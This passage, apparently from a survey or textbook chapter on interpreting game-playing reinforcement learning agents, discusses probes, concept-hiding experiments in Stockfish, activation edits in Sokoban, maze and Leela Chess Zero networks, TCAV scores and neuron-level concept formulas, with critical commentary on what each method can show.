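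McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something correlated with it. Testing on new positions doesn't solve this if the two are also correlated there. They also know of no r² value above which a concept is definitely represented, and they describe their results as correlations that don't establish causes.

### Concepts in Hex, and which part of the agent has them first

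In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used probes and tests of play to study an AlphaZero agent for Hex. In this game, two players fill cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. A basic concept is the bridge, in which a player can connect two pieces by filling either of the two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other.

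For each of nine such patterns, the researchers generated 2,500 boards with and without it. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. The scrambled boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The difference in probe accuracy between real and scrambled boards is called selectivity.

Lovering and colleagues made two versions of each concept. In the short-term version, the pattern is connected to the player's edges, so using it wins the game at once. In the long-term version, it lies somewhere on the board and would help only later. Linear probes found short-term concepts most accurately in the network's final layers and long-term concepts in its middle layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term concepts may need more layers because they depend on more of the board, or that they are represented near the output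 because they determine the next move. A probe could also succeed by detecting that a player is about to win, because breaking up a pattern that connects two edges also removes the immediate win. That information would probably be in the final layers, since the network has to predict the winner.

The researchers tested whether the agent could act on the concepts by building 100 boards per concept on which it would lose unless it replied correctly to a threat. By the end of training, it could use all the concepts that help to connect pieces. It did less well with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and still played in them in a quarter of the tests. Probes also decoded dead cells less well. The researchers suggest that the agent has little reason to avoid wasted moves when they don't change who wins.

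The Hex agent's search began to pass the tests before its network could pass them alone and before probes could decode the concepts from the network. Lovering and colleagues conclude that concepts emerge first in the search. The search can find the winning reply by trying out moves, and the network is then trained to reproduce the search's choices. The exact order depends on the threshold for a first improvement, which they set at 5% above the starting level, and the correct move had begun to stand out from the alternatives before the agent could pass the tests. But if this conclusion is right, an agent that uses search can act on a concept that no probe can yet find in its network.

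The researchers' tests show that the agent can play the right move, but not that it does so by using the representation the probe found. A general rule such as "stop the opponent's nearly finished chain" could also solve every test. The researchers point out that they didn't check whether the agent misplays a concept on the same boards where the network fails to represent it.

### Hiding a concept from Stockfish

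If probe accuracy measured how important a concept is to an agent, hiding an accurately decoded concept from the agent during training should make it play much worse. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this with the neural network that newer versions of Stockfish use to evaluate positions. They trained one network on all the data and six others that each had one concept hidden, by skipping every training position in which that concept was true. This removed at most 14% of the positions. Other positions replaced the skipped ones, so each training batch stayed the same size (Pálsson, 2024, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*).

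Five of the concepts were ones that chess players recognise. The sixth, having exactly five pawns on dark squares, was deliberately meaningless. Each restricted network played 9,000 games against the regular one. The drop in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, serves as the measure of importance:

| Hidden concept | Score against the regular network | Elo drop |
|---|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
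| Only one side has a bishop pair | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The drop for the five pawns is too small to distinguish from zero. The order broadly agrees with chess books, especially in ranking the bishop pair well above the knight pair.

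The researchers then probed the network's second layer with a million positions from human games, using a linear probe, a probe made of decision trees, and a small neural network. Accuracy was highest for the queen concept and lowest for the five pawns, as one would hope. But it was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair, although hiding the bishop pair lowered Elo about twice as much as hiding the knight pair. Someone with only the probe results would have judged the two pairs equally important.

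Across the six concepts, Pálsson and Björnsson correlated the Elo drop with three measures: accuracy in the regular network, the loss of accuracy when the concept was hidden during training, and the gain in accuracy over an untrained network.

| Probe | Accuracy | Loss when hidden | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

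They call the link between accuracy and importance moderate, which overstates it. With six concepts, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none in the first column does. They also tried to predict each concept's Elo drop from the results for the other five. Predictions using the linear probe's accuracy were off by 9.6 points on average, only slightly better than the 10.2 points from guessing the average drop of the other five concepts.

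The loss of accuracy when a concept was hidden was a much better predictor. With the neural probe, it reduced the average error to 3.7 points. However, measuring it requires training a second network without the concept, and anyone who has that network can let the two play each other instead. Subtracting the accuracy for an untrained network didn't improve the predictions. This control can still show what training added to the network, but the network may have learned a concept without gaining much from it.

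For the four less important concepts, accuracy stayed about the same when the concept was hidden. A probe could tell whether only one side had a pair of knights almost as well from a network that had never trained on such a position as from one that had. This is possible because the network still has to process where the knights are, and a probe can work out the rest. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network specifically represents the knight pair.

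The Elo drop is an imperfect measure of importance too, because skipping positions changes more than one concept. The network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, as expected, but the one trained without knight-pair advantages overvalued the second knight. Some of the lost strength may come from side effects like this. The drop also measures how much the network gains from training on the skipped positions, and the regular network could benefit from that training without using the representation that the probe reads. Pálsson also notes that Stockfish's network learns by supervised training on existing positions and not by playing. The experiment therefore doesn't directly test a reinforcement learning agent, though it is a good test of the assumption behind many probing studies.

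### From a decoded concept to a decision

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applies linear probes to all 18 layers of a large chess network, on the principle that if the model "truly understands a concept", some direction in its activations should separate positions with the concept from positions without it. The knight pair in Stockfish shows why the converse doesn't follow, so a successful probe doesn't prove that the model understands the concept.

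*Playing Dumb* (2026) tests whether decodable concepts account for behaviour in Maia-2, a network that imitates human chess players at a chosen skill level. The researchers trained probes for 172 concepts at each of 11 levels, using the same positions throughout. Accuracy stayed largely flat from ratings below 1100 to ratings of 2000 and above, including for king safety and tactical patterns. The network therefore carries about as much decodable information about these concepts when it imitates a beginner as when it imitates a strong player, so the amount of information can't explain why its moves differ. However, because each level had its own probes, the network may store the same concepts differently at different levels.

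Probing also works outside board games. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports that Buurmeijer and colleagues decoded physical states and relations, such as one object resting on another, from networks that control robots. Probes are a good way to check whether a network has the information an explanation needs, as long as controls rule out easier sources of that information.

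A probe therefore gives a concept-based explanation of what the network contains, but not of why the agent took a particular action. At the DoorKey door, it would return "door locked: yes" whether the agent toggled or turned left. It is also limited to concepts that someone has labeled, whereas *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for new ones in the network itself.

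Researchers can use a probe to start looking for causes, because its weights point to activations they can change, as they have done in agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. McGrath and colleagues considered this for AlphaZero but noted that changing the activations associated with "the queen can be captured" may put the network into a state that no real position would produce. Researchers might then learn little from its next move about how it normally plays.

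## Changing a concept inside the network and watching the action

A probe's weights define a direction in the activations, and moving the activations in that direction changes the concept value that the probe returns. This lets researchers test whether the agent uses the concept. Suppose a probe with weights w decodes "door open" from the DoorKey agent's activations h. The basic edit adds a multiple of those weights while the network is running:

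$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Replacing the activation h with h′ = h + αw, where w is the probe's weight vector, raises the probe's score for "open" by α‖w‖². The later layers then compute an action from h′, while the input image still shows a locked door.

If the agent walks forward instead of toggling after the edit, it may be using the concept, but the edit may also have disrupted its other activations. Researchers can repeat the edit with a random direction of the same length, which should rarely produce the predicted action. They can also set the concept to its current value, which should change nothing. They can then check whether the agent still completes its task, because if it steps forward and then wanders, the edit has probably damaged more than one concept.

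### Two concepts in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish, which is why researchers often use the game to study planning.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examines a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent. The agent is model-free, meaning it has no built-in model of the game for trying out moves. Its network has a memory that lasts from one step to the next, and it runs through its three layers three times before each action. Each run is called a tick. Every layer keeps 32 numbers for each square of the 8×8 grid, so researchers can look up what the network stores about a particular square.

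The researchers chose two concepts that apply to each square separately. One is the direction of the agent's next move onto the square, and the other is the direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers had to watch the rest of each episode to assign them.

They then trained linear probes on the 32 numbers of a single square, using 3,000 episodes, and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Most squares have the value "never", so a probe could be highly accurate by always predicting it. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed cases for each value and averages the five results.

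Probes on the activations scored far higher than probes on the raw board at all three layers. Giving the probes a 3×3 patch of squares helped the raw-board probes considerably but hardly improved the activation probes. This suggests that the network stores each part of its plan at the square where that part will happen.

### How the plan forms

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded directions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes began as fragments that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one example, a direct but impossible route appeared first and a longer one replaced it. In another, the plan switched a box to a different target. The researchers interpret this as a search that evaluates and revises plans, but selected examples can't show how often it happens.

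They also held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over those ticks, so the decoded plan became a better prediction of what the agent went on to do.

Across versions of the agent saved during training, the better the probes could decode the two concepts, the more extra levels the agent solved when it had five additional steps to compute. This correlation is weaker evidence that the agent uses the concepts, since many abilities improve together during training.

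### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the plan affects behaviour, the researchers built two sets of 200 levels, with each set made up of 25 designs in eight orientations. In the first set, the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes. In the second, it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

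At every step, the researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the direction for the move that would start the agent or the box on the long route, until it had made that move. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. This criterion also guards against side effects, because an agent that could no longer play would fail.

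For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from five untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with one standard deviation:

| Edited layer | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
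| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained directions worked much better on average than the random controls, but the controls' results varied widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, the random probes' success rate had a mean of 27.8 and a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of the five must have succeeded in well over half the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it. The evidence is clearest for the box's route at layer 3, where random edits almost never worked.

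The edits also changed the plan on squares that the researchers hadn't touched. The probes often decoded a complete new route that continued from the edited squares. This is stronger evidence of planning than a single changed action, because it suggests that the network computed the rest of the route from the edited squares.

### The same concepts on harder levels

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent with the same design and probed it for almost the same concepts. On hard levels, their probes reached F1 scores of 86.4% for the boxes' directions and 72.3% for the agent's. The box probe correctly predicted over 90% of pushes even 50 steps in advance.

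They edited the activations differently. Instead of always adding the whole probe direction p, they made the smallest change that raised the probe's score to a chosen level α:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

For example, p = (1, 2) and h = (2, −1) give a score of 0. Adding p once, as Bush and colleagues did, produces (3, 1), which has a score of 5. With α = 10, the other formula adds 2p and produces (4, 3), which has a score of 10. If the activations had already been (4, 3), that formula would have changed nothing, while adding p would have raised the score to 15. They also set the scores of the competing directions to zero.

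They tested single steps on hard levels and counted how often the agent or box then moved in the direction they had written into the network. Box edits succeeded in 49.3% of cases, and agent edits in only 7.1%. Many of the failed box edits would have pushed a box where it would get stuck, so they also reported a best case, counting an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping a box. On this generous measure, which gives each case three chances to succeed, the success rates were 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

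The same experiment shows that how well a probe decodes a concept is a poor predictor of whether the agent uses it. The probe for which box comes next had an F1 score of 74.2%, slightly higher than the probe for the agent's directions, but edits based on the next-box probe succeeded only 5.5% of the time.

Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the earlier study by Bush and colleagues for using "toy" levels, most of which don't require long-term planning, and say that their own more precise edit is necessary to see effects on hard levels. The criticism is fair for the earlier edits, which Bush and colleagues tried only on levels they had designed with two clear routes. But it doesn't apply to the probes, which Bush and colleagues tested on standard levels, though not on the hardest set.

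Both studies found that the agent has a decodable plan for the boxes, that the plan improves with more computation, and that changing it changes behaviour. Their conclusions differ on whether the agent searches. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compares the values of several plans and picks the best, although they have low confidence in this view. They also saw the agent return to a better plan once they stopped editing, so one edit doesn't necessarily commit it to a new route.

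A failed edit doesn't show that the agent ignores the concept, because the edit itself may be at fault. High values of α could make the agent act at random, and low values might do nothing. The researchers also edited only the current square of the box or agent, so the rest of the board still held the old plan. They suspect that these contradictions made the network malfunction, a problem McGrath and colleagues foresaw for AlphaZero.

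The plan also helps to explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 in reward with every step. At the start of these circles, the box probe's F1 score was 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other episodes, and it then improved faster than usual. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent apparently circles to gain time to finish its plan, which nobody could tell from the individual moves.

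### Finding the plan without a probe

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined all 96 channels in the same network. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square, taken across the whole board. In 59 of the channels, which the paper called path channels, a high value on a square meant that a box or the agent would later move from there in a particular direction.

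To test whether ordinary play depends on the path channels, the researchers erased what each one had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current picture. This keeps the activations closer to normal than setting them to zero would. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly selected path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Erasing a representation shows that the agent needs it to play well, whereas an edit that redirects the agent shows only that the representation can influence the action.

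They also rewrote channels to make the agent take a different action:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next action for the whole board | 99.7% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe's direction | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe's direction | 20.7% |

The highest score is the least informative about planning, because the channels behind it feed the part of the network that outputs the action, so rewriting them is close to choosing the action by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes "find a predictive, not causal representation", since the probes also put weight on channels that only accompany the plan. This conclusion is too strong for the boxes, where the probe did almost as well as the channels. The probe figures also match those from the 2024 study's hard levels, so the comparison may not be fair.

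For the agent's own movements, the probe clearly missed much of the effect. The researchers add that they didn't exclude steps when the agent was pushing a box, though the agent-movement channels matter only when it isn't. This may also explain why the same concept seemed to have such a strong effect in Bush and colleagues' experiments. In their levels with two routes for the agent, all the boxes were in another part of the board, so the agent had to walk there before it could push anything.

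The network's weights show how the plan forms. Some weights start short path segments next to boxes and targets, and others extend each segment one square at a time, forward or backward. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a segment and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the weights between the two directions left both routes active.

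This mechanism supports the view that the agent chooses between competing plans, which the 2024 study had doubted. Predicting that the agent will take the shorter route usually works, but it doesn't describe how the network chooses, because the path channels don't encode a route's length. Shorter routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

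The researchers analyzed only one network in detail, but they found the same mechanisms in four others they trained separately. All five have the DRC design, which keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, making a plan unusually easy to find.

### Moving a goal in a maze

An edit can work even if it changes only part of what drives the behaviour. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

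Halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 of 128 channels that were active where the cheese was. They replaced these channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the action changed in 11% of mazes. This control shows that the channels also affect the agent through something other than the cheese's position.

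The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation, out of 32,768, to 5.5. The agent then often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, but squares far from its usual path to the corner were hard to target. To measure this, the researchers averaged the probability of each correct step along the direct path to a square. The average over all squares in small mazes was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers hadn't found.

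Mini and colleagues also recorded how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference from the activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect, perhaps because the network already represented the cheese as strongly as it could. If they had only tried adding it, they might have concluded that the agent doesn't use this representation.

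### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero, without its usual search. They asked whether the network, when choosing a move, looks ahead to its own following move, which they call the third move because the opponent moves in between. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move.

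"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, the paper makes a small change to the position that strongly affects Leela's choice of move but hardly affects the weaker network's. It then copies the activations for one square from the changed position into the original and measures how much less likely Leela is to choose the right move. An advantage of this technique, called activation patching, is that the copied values come from a real run of the network. But the mixture of values from two positions may never occur in play.

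At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered them by 0.55 on average. Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that passes information from the third move's destination to the first's. Cutting this single connection often had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other connections in that head. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

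Patching shows that a square holds information the network needs, but not what that information is. The h4 square might encode that the network's rook will land there, or a simpler fact, such as that the square is weak. The evidence from the attention head and the probe makes the first interpretation more plausible. Because of the filtering, the result applies to difficult puzzles, often with sacrifices, and not to chess positions in general.

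In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis and found weaker effects for the fifth and seventh moves. The results depended heavily on the type of puzzle, and the attention head mattered most when checkmate was near. In positions with two good continuations, patching the third move of one often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it considers both. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

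### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A concept can influence the network without deciding the action. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) computed which move Leela would play at each layer if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle layer, but the final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them.

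In one puzzle with a forced checkmate in two moves, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8%. Cutting the connection that Jenner and colleagues had found lowered this to 1.0%, so the network was still using its representation of the future move, but not enough to play the winning move.

Most forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that kept the king safe and reduced the opponent's threats. Sandmann and colleagues edited a late layer so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice of move, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the best edit solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before. This gain was much larger than the gain from edits in random directions.

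This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. But with the same edit, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit does more than uncover answers the network had already found. It may simply make the network more likely to choose risky moves, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

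## Concept scores, neuron descriptions and distilled copies of a trained agent

Editing an agent's activations shows what the agent does after a change of a chosen size. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues developed for image classifiers, measures how the network's output would begin to change if the activations moved slightly in the same direction. It needs only a gradient for each state, so a researcher can apply it to thousands of states without rerunning the agent.

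### From examples to a score

The user collects examples that contain the concept and examples that don't, records the network's activations h for both, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's side. It is the same kind of object as the weights of a linear probe, but TCAV uses it differently.

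Let Q_a(h) be the score that the later layers compute for action a from the activations. The sensitivity of that score to concept C in state s is its derivative along the vector:

$$S_{C,a}(s) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{Q_a(h(s) + \epsilon v_C) - Q_a(h(s))}{\epsilon} = \nabla_h Q_a(h(s)) \cdot v_C$$

The state value or a policy's logit can take the place of Q_a. The TCAV score is the fraction of states in which the sensitivity is positive:

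$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,a} = \frac{|\{s \in X_a : S_{C,a}(s) > 0\}|}{|X_a|}$$

For a classifier, X_a contains all images with a certain label. An agent's states have no such labels, so the researcher has to choose the set, for example all states in which the agent took action a.

Suppose a layer of the DoorKey agent has two activations, and the vector for "holds the key" is (0.8, 0.6). The table gives invented gradients of the toggle action's score in five states. The last column uses a vector about ten degrees away from this one, which a slightly different set of examples might produce.

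| State | Gradient | Derivative along (0.8, 0.6) | Derivative along (0.9, 0.44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.6) | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| 4 | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 5 | (−2.0, −0.5) | −1.90 | −2.02 |

With the original vector, four of the five derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Their average is −0.06, however, because the one negative value outweighs the four positive ones. With the other vector, the derivative for state 3 falls just below zero and the score drops to 0.6, although hardly anything else changes.

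The original paper, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), acknowledges that the score depends only on the sign of the derivative and suggests that other measures could include its size. *CEBaB* (2022), which tests explanations of language models, does this by using the derivative itself instead of the count.

A linear classifier can usually find a direction that separates two small sets of activations, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the concept vector many times and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that keeps the concept examples fixed and changes the random examples each time. It compares the resulting scores with those of vectors fitted between pairs of random sets, and counts a concept as meaningful if the difference has a p-value below 0.01. This guards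 against chance results from sampling, but it can't detect a bias in the concept examples, because the same bias is present in every repetition.

### Concept vectors in chess and other games

*Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) uses concept vectors to write chess commentary. The researchers take their concepts from Stockfish 8 and fit a vector for each one in Leela Chess Zero, at the last layer before the parts that output the move and the value. For each position and move, they select the most important concepts and pass them to a language model, which writes the comment. This is a sensible way to give the language model chess information it may lack. But a comment that mentions king safety could be true of the position without giving the network's reason for the move.

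*Understanding RL Vision* makes a related measurement on an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun. It traces the agent's value output back to a hidden layer and shows which objects on the screen raise or lower its value estimate. The features come from the network's activations, so people interpret them afterwards instead of defining them in advance.

### How the examples shape the vector

A concept vector depends on the negative examples as much as on the positive ones, because it points from one set of activations towards the other. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) therefore calls it a relative vector. For an image classifier, the negative examples are usually random photographs. For an agent, the examples come from its own play, where concepts tend to appear in a fixed order.

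In DoorKey, the agent holds the key only in the later part of an episode. If the researcher compares all states with the key to all states without it, the vector will also point towards "closer to the door" and "closer to the goal". The state value rises as the agent nears the goal, so the score for "holds the key" could be close to 1 even if the network's value output did not depend on the key. The test against random examples wouldn't catch this, because holding the key always coincides with being later in the episode. A better comparison would use pairs of states with the agent in the same place, one with the key and one without.

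Concepts can also become entangled because the network stores them in overlapping directions. If the vectors for "holds the key" and "faces the door" are unit vectors 60 degrees apart, moving one unit along either also moves half a unit along the other. A score for "holds the key" then includes part of the effect of facing the door.

### One concept, different scores at different layers

The researcher also has to choose a layer. *FastCAV* (2025) repeats the usual rule that if the classifier separates the examples poorly, the network has not sufficiently learned the concept at that layer. As with any linear probe, poor separation doesn't prove that the information is absent. Even when a concept is perfectly separable at two layers, its scores at those layers can differ.

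In the earlier example with coloured keys, h₁ is 1 for a red key and h₂ is 1 for a red door. Suppose the score for toggling is 1 if the colours match and 0 otherwise. Computed from the earlier layer, this is

$$Q = 1 - h_1 - h_2 + 2h_1h_2, \qquad \frac{\partial Q}{\partial h_1} = 2h_2 - 1$$

The vector for "the key is red" is (1, 0). The derivative along it is 1 if the door is red and −1 if it is blue. If both door colours are equally common, the TCAV score is 0.5, which the test would treat as no effect. But the key's colour determines in every state whether the agent should toggle. Its effect has no consistent sign, because a red key helps with a red door and not with a blue one.

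The later layer also contains h₃ = h₁h₂, and the score is 1 − h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃. A linear classifier can still separate red keys from blue ones by h₁ alone, so the vector is (1, 0, 0). The derivative along it is −1 in every state, and the TCAV score is 0. A reader would wrongly conclude that a red key always makes toggling less attractive, because moving along the vector changes h₁ but not h₃, while a real change of key would often change both.

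A linear output layer, which many deep Q-networks have, also forces every concept score at the layer before it to be exactly 0 or 1. If Q_a = w_a · h + b_a, the gradient with respect to h is w_a in every state, and a slight change in the concept vector can switch the score from one extreme to the other. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats concept vectors as random because they depend on which examples the researcher drew. It finds that the hard count can have a large variance, which in some cases doesn't vanish. Averaging counts over several vectors helps, but it takes more computation and tends to make the scores too conservative.

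### Small changes and whole ones

The derivative measures only the effect of a tiny change, as in gradient saliency maps, but a door is either locked or open. Suppose the DoorKey agent's activation u is 0 for a locked door and 2 for an open one, and the score for walking forward is max(0, u − 1). At a locked door, the derivative is 0, so the state doesn't count as positive, but setting u to 2 would raise the score from 0 to 1, which could well change the action.

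Conversely, a derivative can be positive in every state but so small that no realistic change in the concept would alter the agent's choice. Full edits to the activations, such as those in the Sokoban studies, can detect both cases. A TCAV score is useful for deciding which concepts to test that way, but it doesn't by itself establish that the agent uses a concept.

### Matching a formula to a neuron

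Concept vector methods start with a concept and find a direction for it across many activations. In *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Huang and Zuo (2025) instead start with a single neuron, one number in the network's activations, and look for a description that fits it.

The method starts with a list of simple yes-or-no concepts, called atomic concepts. For Blackjack, these specify the player's exact total, the dealer's visible card and whether the player has an ace that can count as 11. The method then combines them with "and", "or" and "not". For example, (P₂₀ or P₂₁) and D₁₀ is true if the player has 20 or 21 and the dealer shows a ten.

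The researchers then record the neuron's activation in 10,000 states and treat it as on when it is above zero. They compare the set of states A in which the neuron is on with the set B in which a formula is true, using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the neuron is on in 3,000 states, the formula is true in 3,100 and both hold in 2,900, the Jaccard similarity is 2,900 / 3,200, or 0.91. Simple accuracy would be misleading here, as it would have been for the Sokoban probes. If a neuron is on in 5% of states, a formula that is never true matches it in the other 95%, but their Jaccard similarity is 0.

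There are too many formulas to try them all, so the method uses a beam search. It keeps the ten best candidates, combines them with each other, scores the results and keeps the ten best, repeating until the formulas contain five concepts. The researchers applied this to the second hidden layer, which has 64 neurons, and left out neurons that were on in 5% of states or fewer.

### What the neurons matched

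The table shows five neurons from the Blackjack agent, a deep Q-network. The weights show how strongly each neuron's activation raises or lowers the values of sticking (taking no more cards) and hitting (taking another).

| Neuron | Best formula | Jaccard | Weight for stick | Weight for hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | Player has 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| 13 | Player has 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
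| 17 | Dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | Player does not have 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |
| 60 | Player has 20 or 21 without a usable ace, dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 |

The first three fit ordinary Blackjack advice. Neuron 28 favours sticking on high totals, while neurons 13 and 17 favour hitting when the player's total is low or the dealer's card is strong.

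Neuron 6 is less convincing than its score suggests, because its formula is true in most states. Only about one starting hand in eight adds up to 9, 10 or 11, so a neuron that was on for every starting hand would have a similarity of about 0.88 with the same formula. The score should be compared with a baseline like this, as a probe's score should.

The description also depends on the vocabulary. "6 to 10" takes five atomic concepts, the maximum, so the search couldn't have added lower totals even if the neuron responded to them. A revised version of the paper derives its intervals automatically from the agent instead of using hand-made ones, and its formula for neuron 13 is "10 or less".

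Jiang and colleagues also studied LunarLander, in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The atomic concepts were ranges of position, speed and angle, plus whether each leg touches the ground. One neuron matched "the left or the right leg touches the ground". Another matched a nearly upright angle with the left leg off the ground, and others involved sideways speed and position. They found similar structures in an agent trained with PPO on a version with continuous engine power, and suggest that networks tend to break the task down in similar ways. However, they described both agents with the same list of concepts, which would make the formulas look alike even if the networks worked differently.

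### Testing the descriptions

To check each formula, the researchers changed a state so that the formula was no longer true. Lowering the player's total from 20 to 14 against a dealer's 9 reduced neuron 28's activation from 2.04 to −1.03, and the agent hit instead of sticking. Changing the dealer's card from 9 to 5 when the player had 15 turned neuron 17 off and changed the action from hit to stick. In LunarLander, moving the spacecraft sideways switched off a neuron and changed which engine the agent chose.

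The revised version concludes that this confirms the neurons' role as "causal rather than correlational". The tests don't support that, because they change the agent's input and so can affect all 64 neurons at once. Any competent Blackjack player sticks on 20 and hits on 14 against a 9, so the action would have changed whether or not neuron 28 influenced it. The tests show that the neuron responds to the player's total as the formula predicts, but only in a few chosen states.

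The published weights allow a rough estimate of the effect of switching off neuron 28 alone. At a total of 20, the neuron adds 2.04 × (0.371 − 0.157), or about 0.44, to the advantage of sticking over hitting. Under the rules of the game, the total advantage is about 1.6, since sticking on 20 usually wins and hitting nearly always goes over 21. If the network's values are roughly right, the agent would still stick without neuron 28.

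Neuron 17 might matter more. With 15 against a 9, hitting is better than sticking by only about 0.07, and the neuron contributes 1.07 × (0.195 − 0.083), or about 0.12, in favour of hitting, so switching it off could change the action. Setting individual activations to zero across many states would test this directly and take little time in a network this small.

### Training a readable copy

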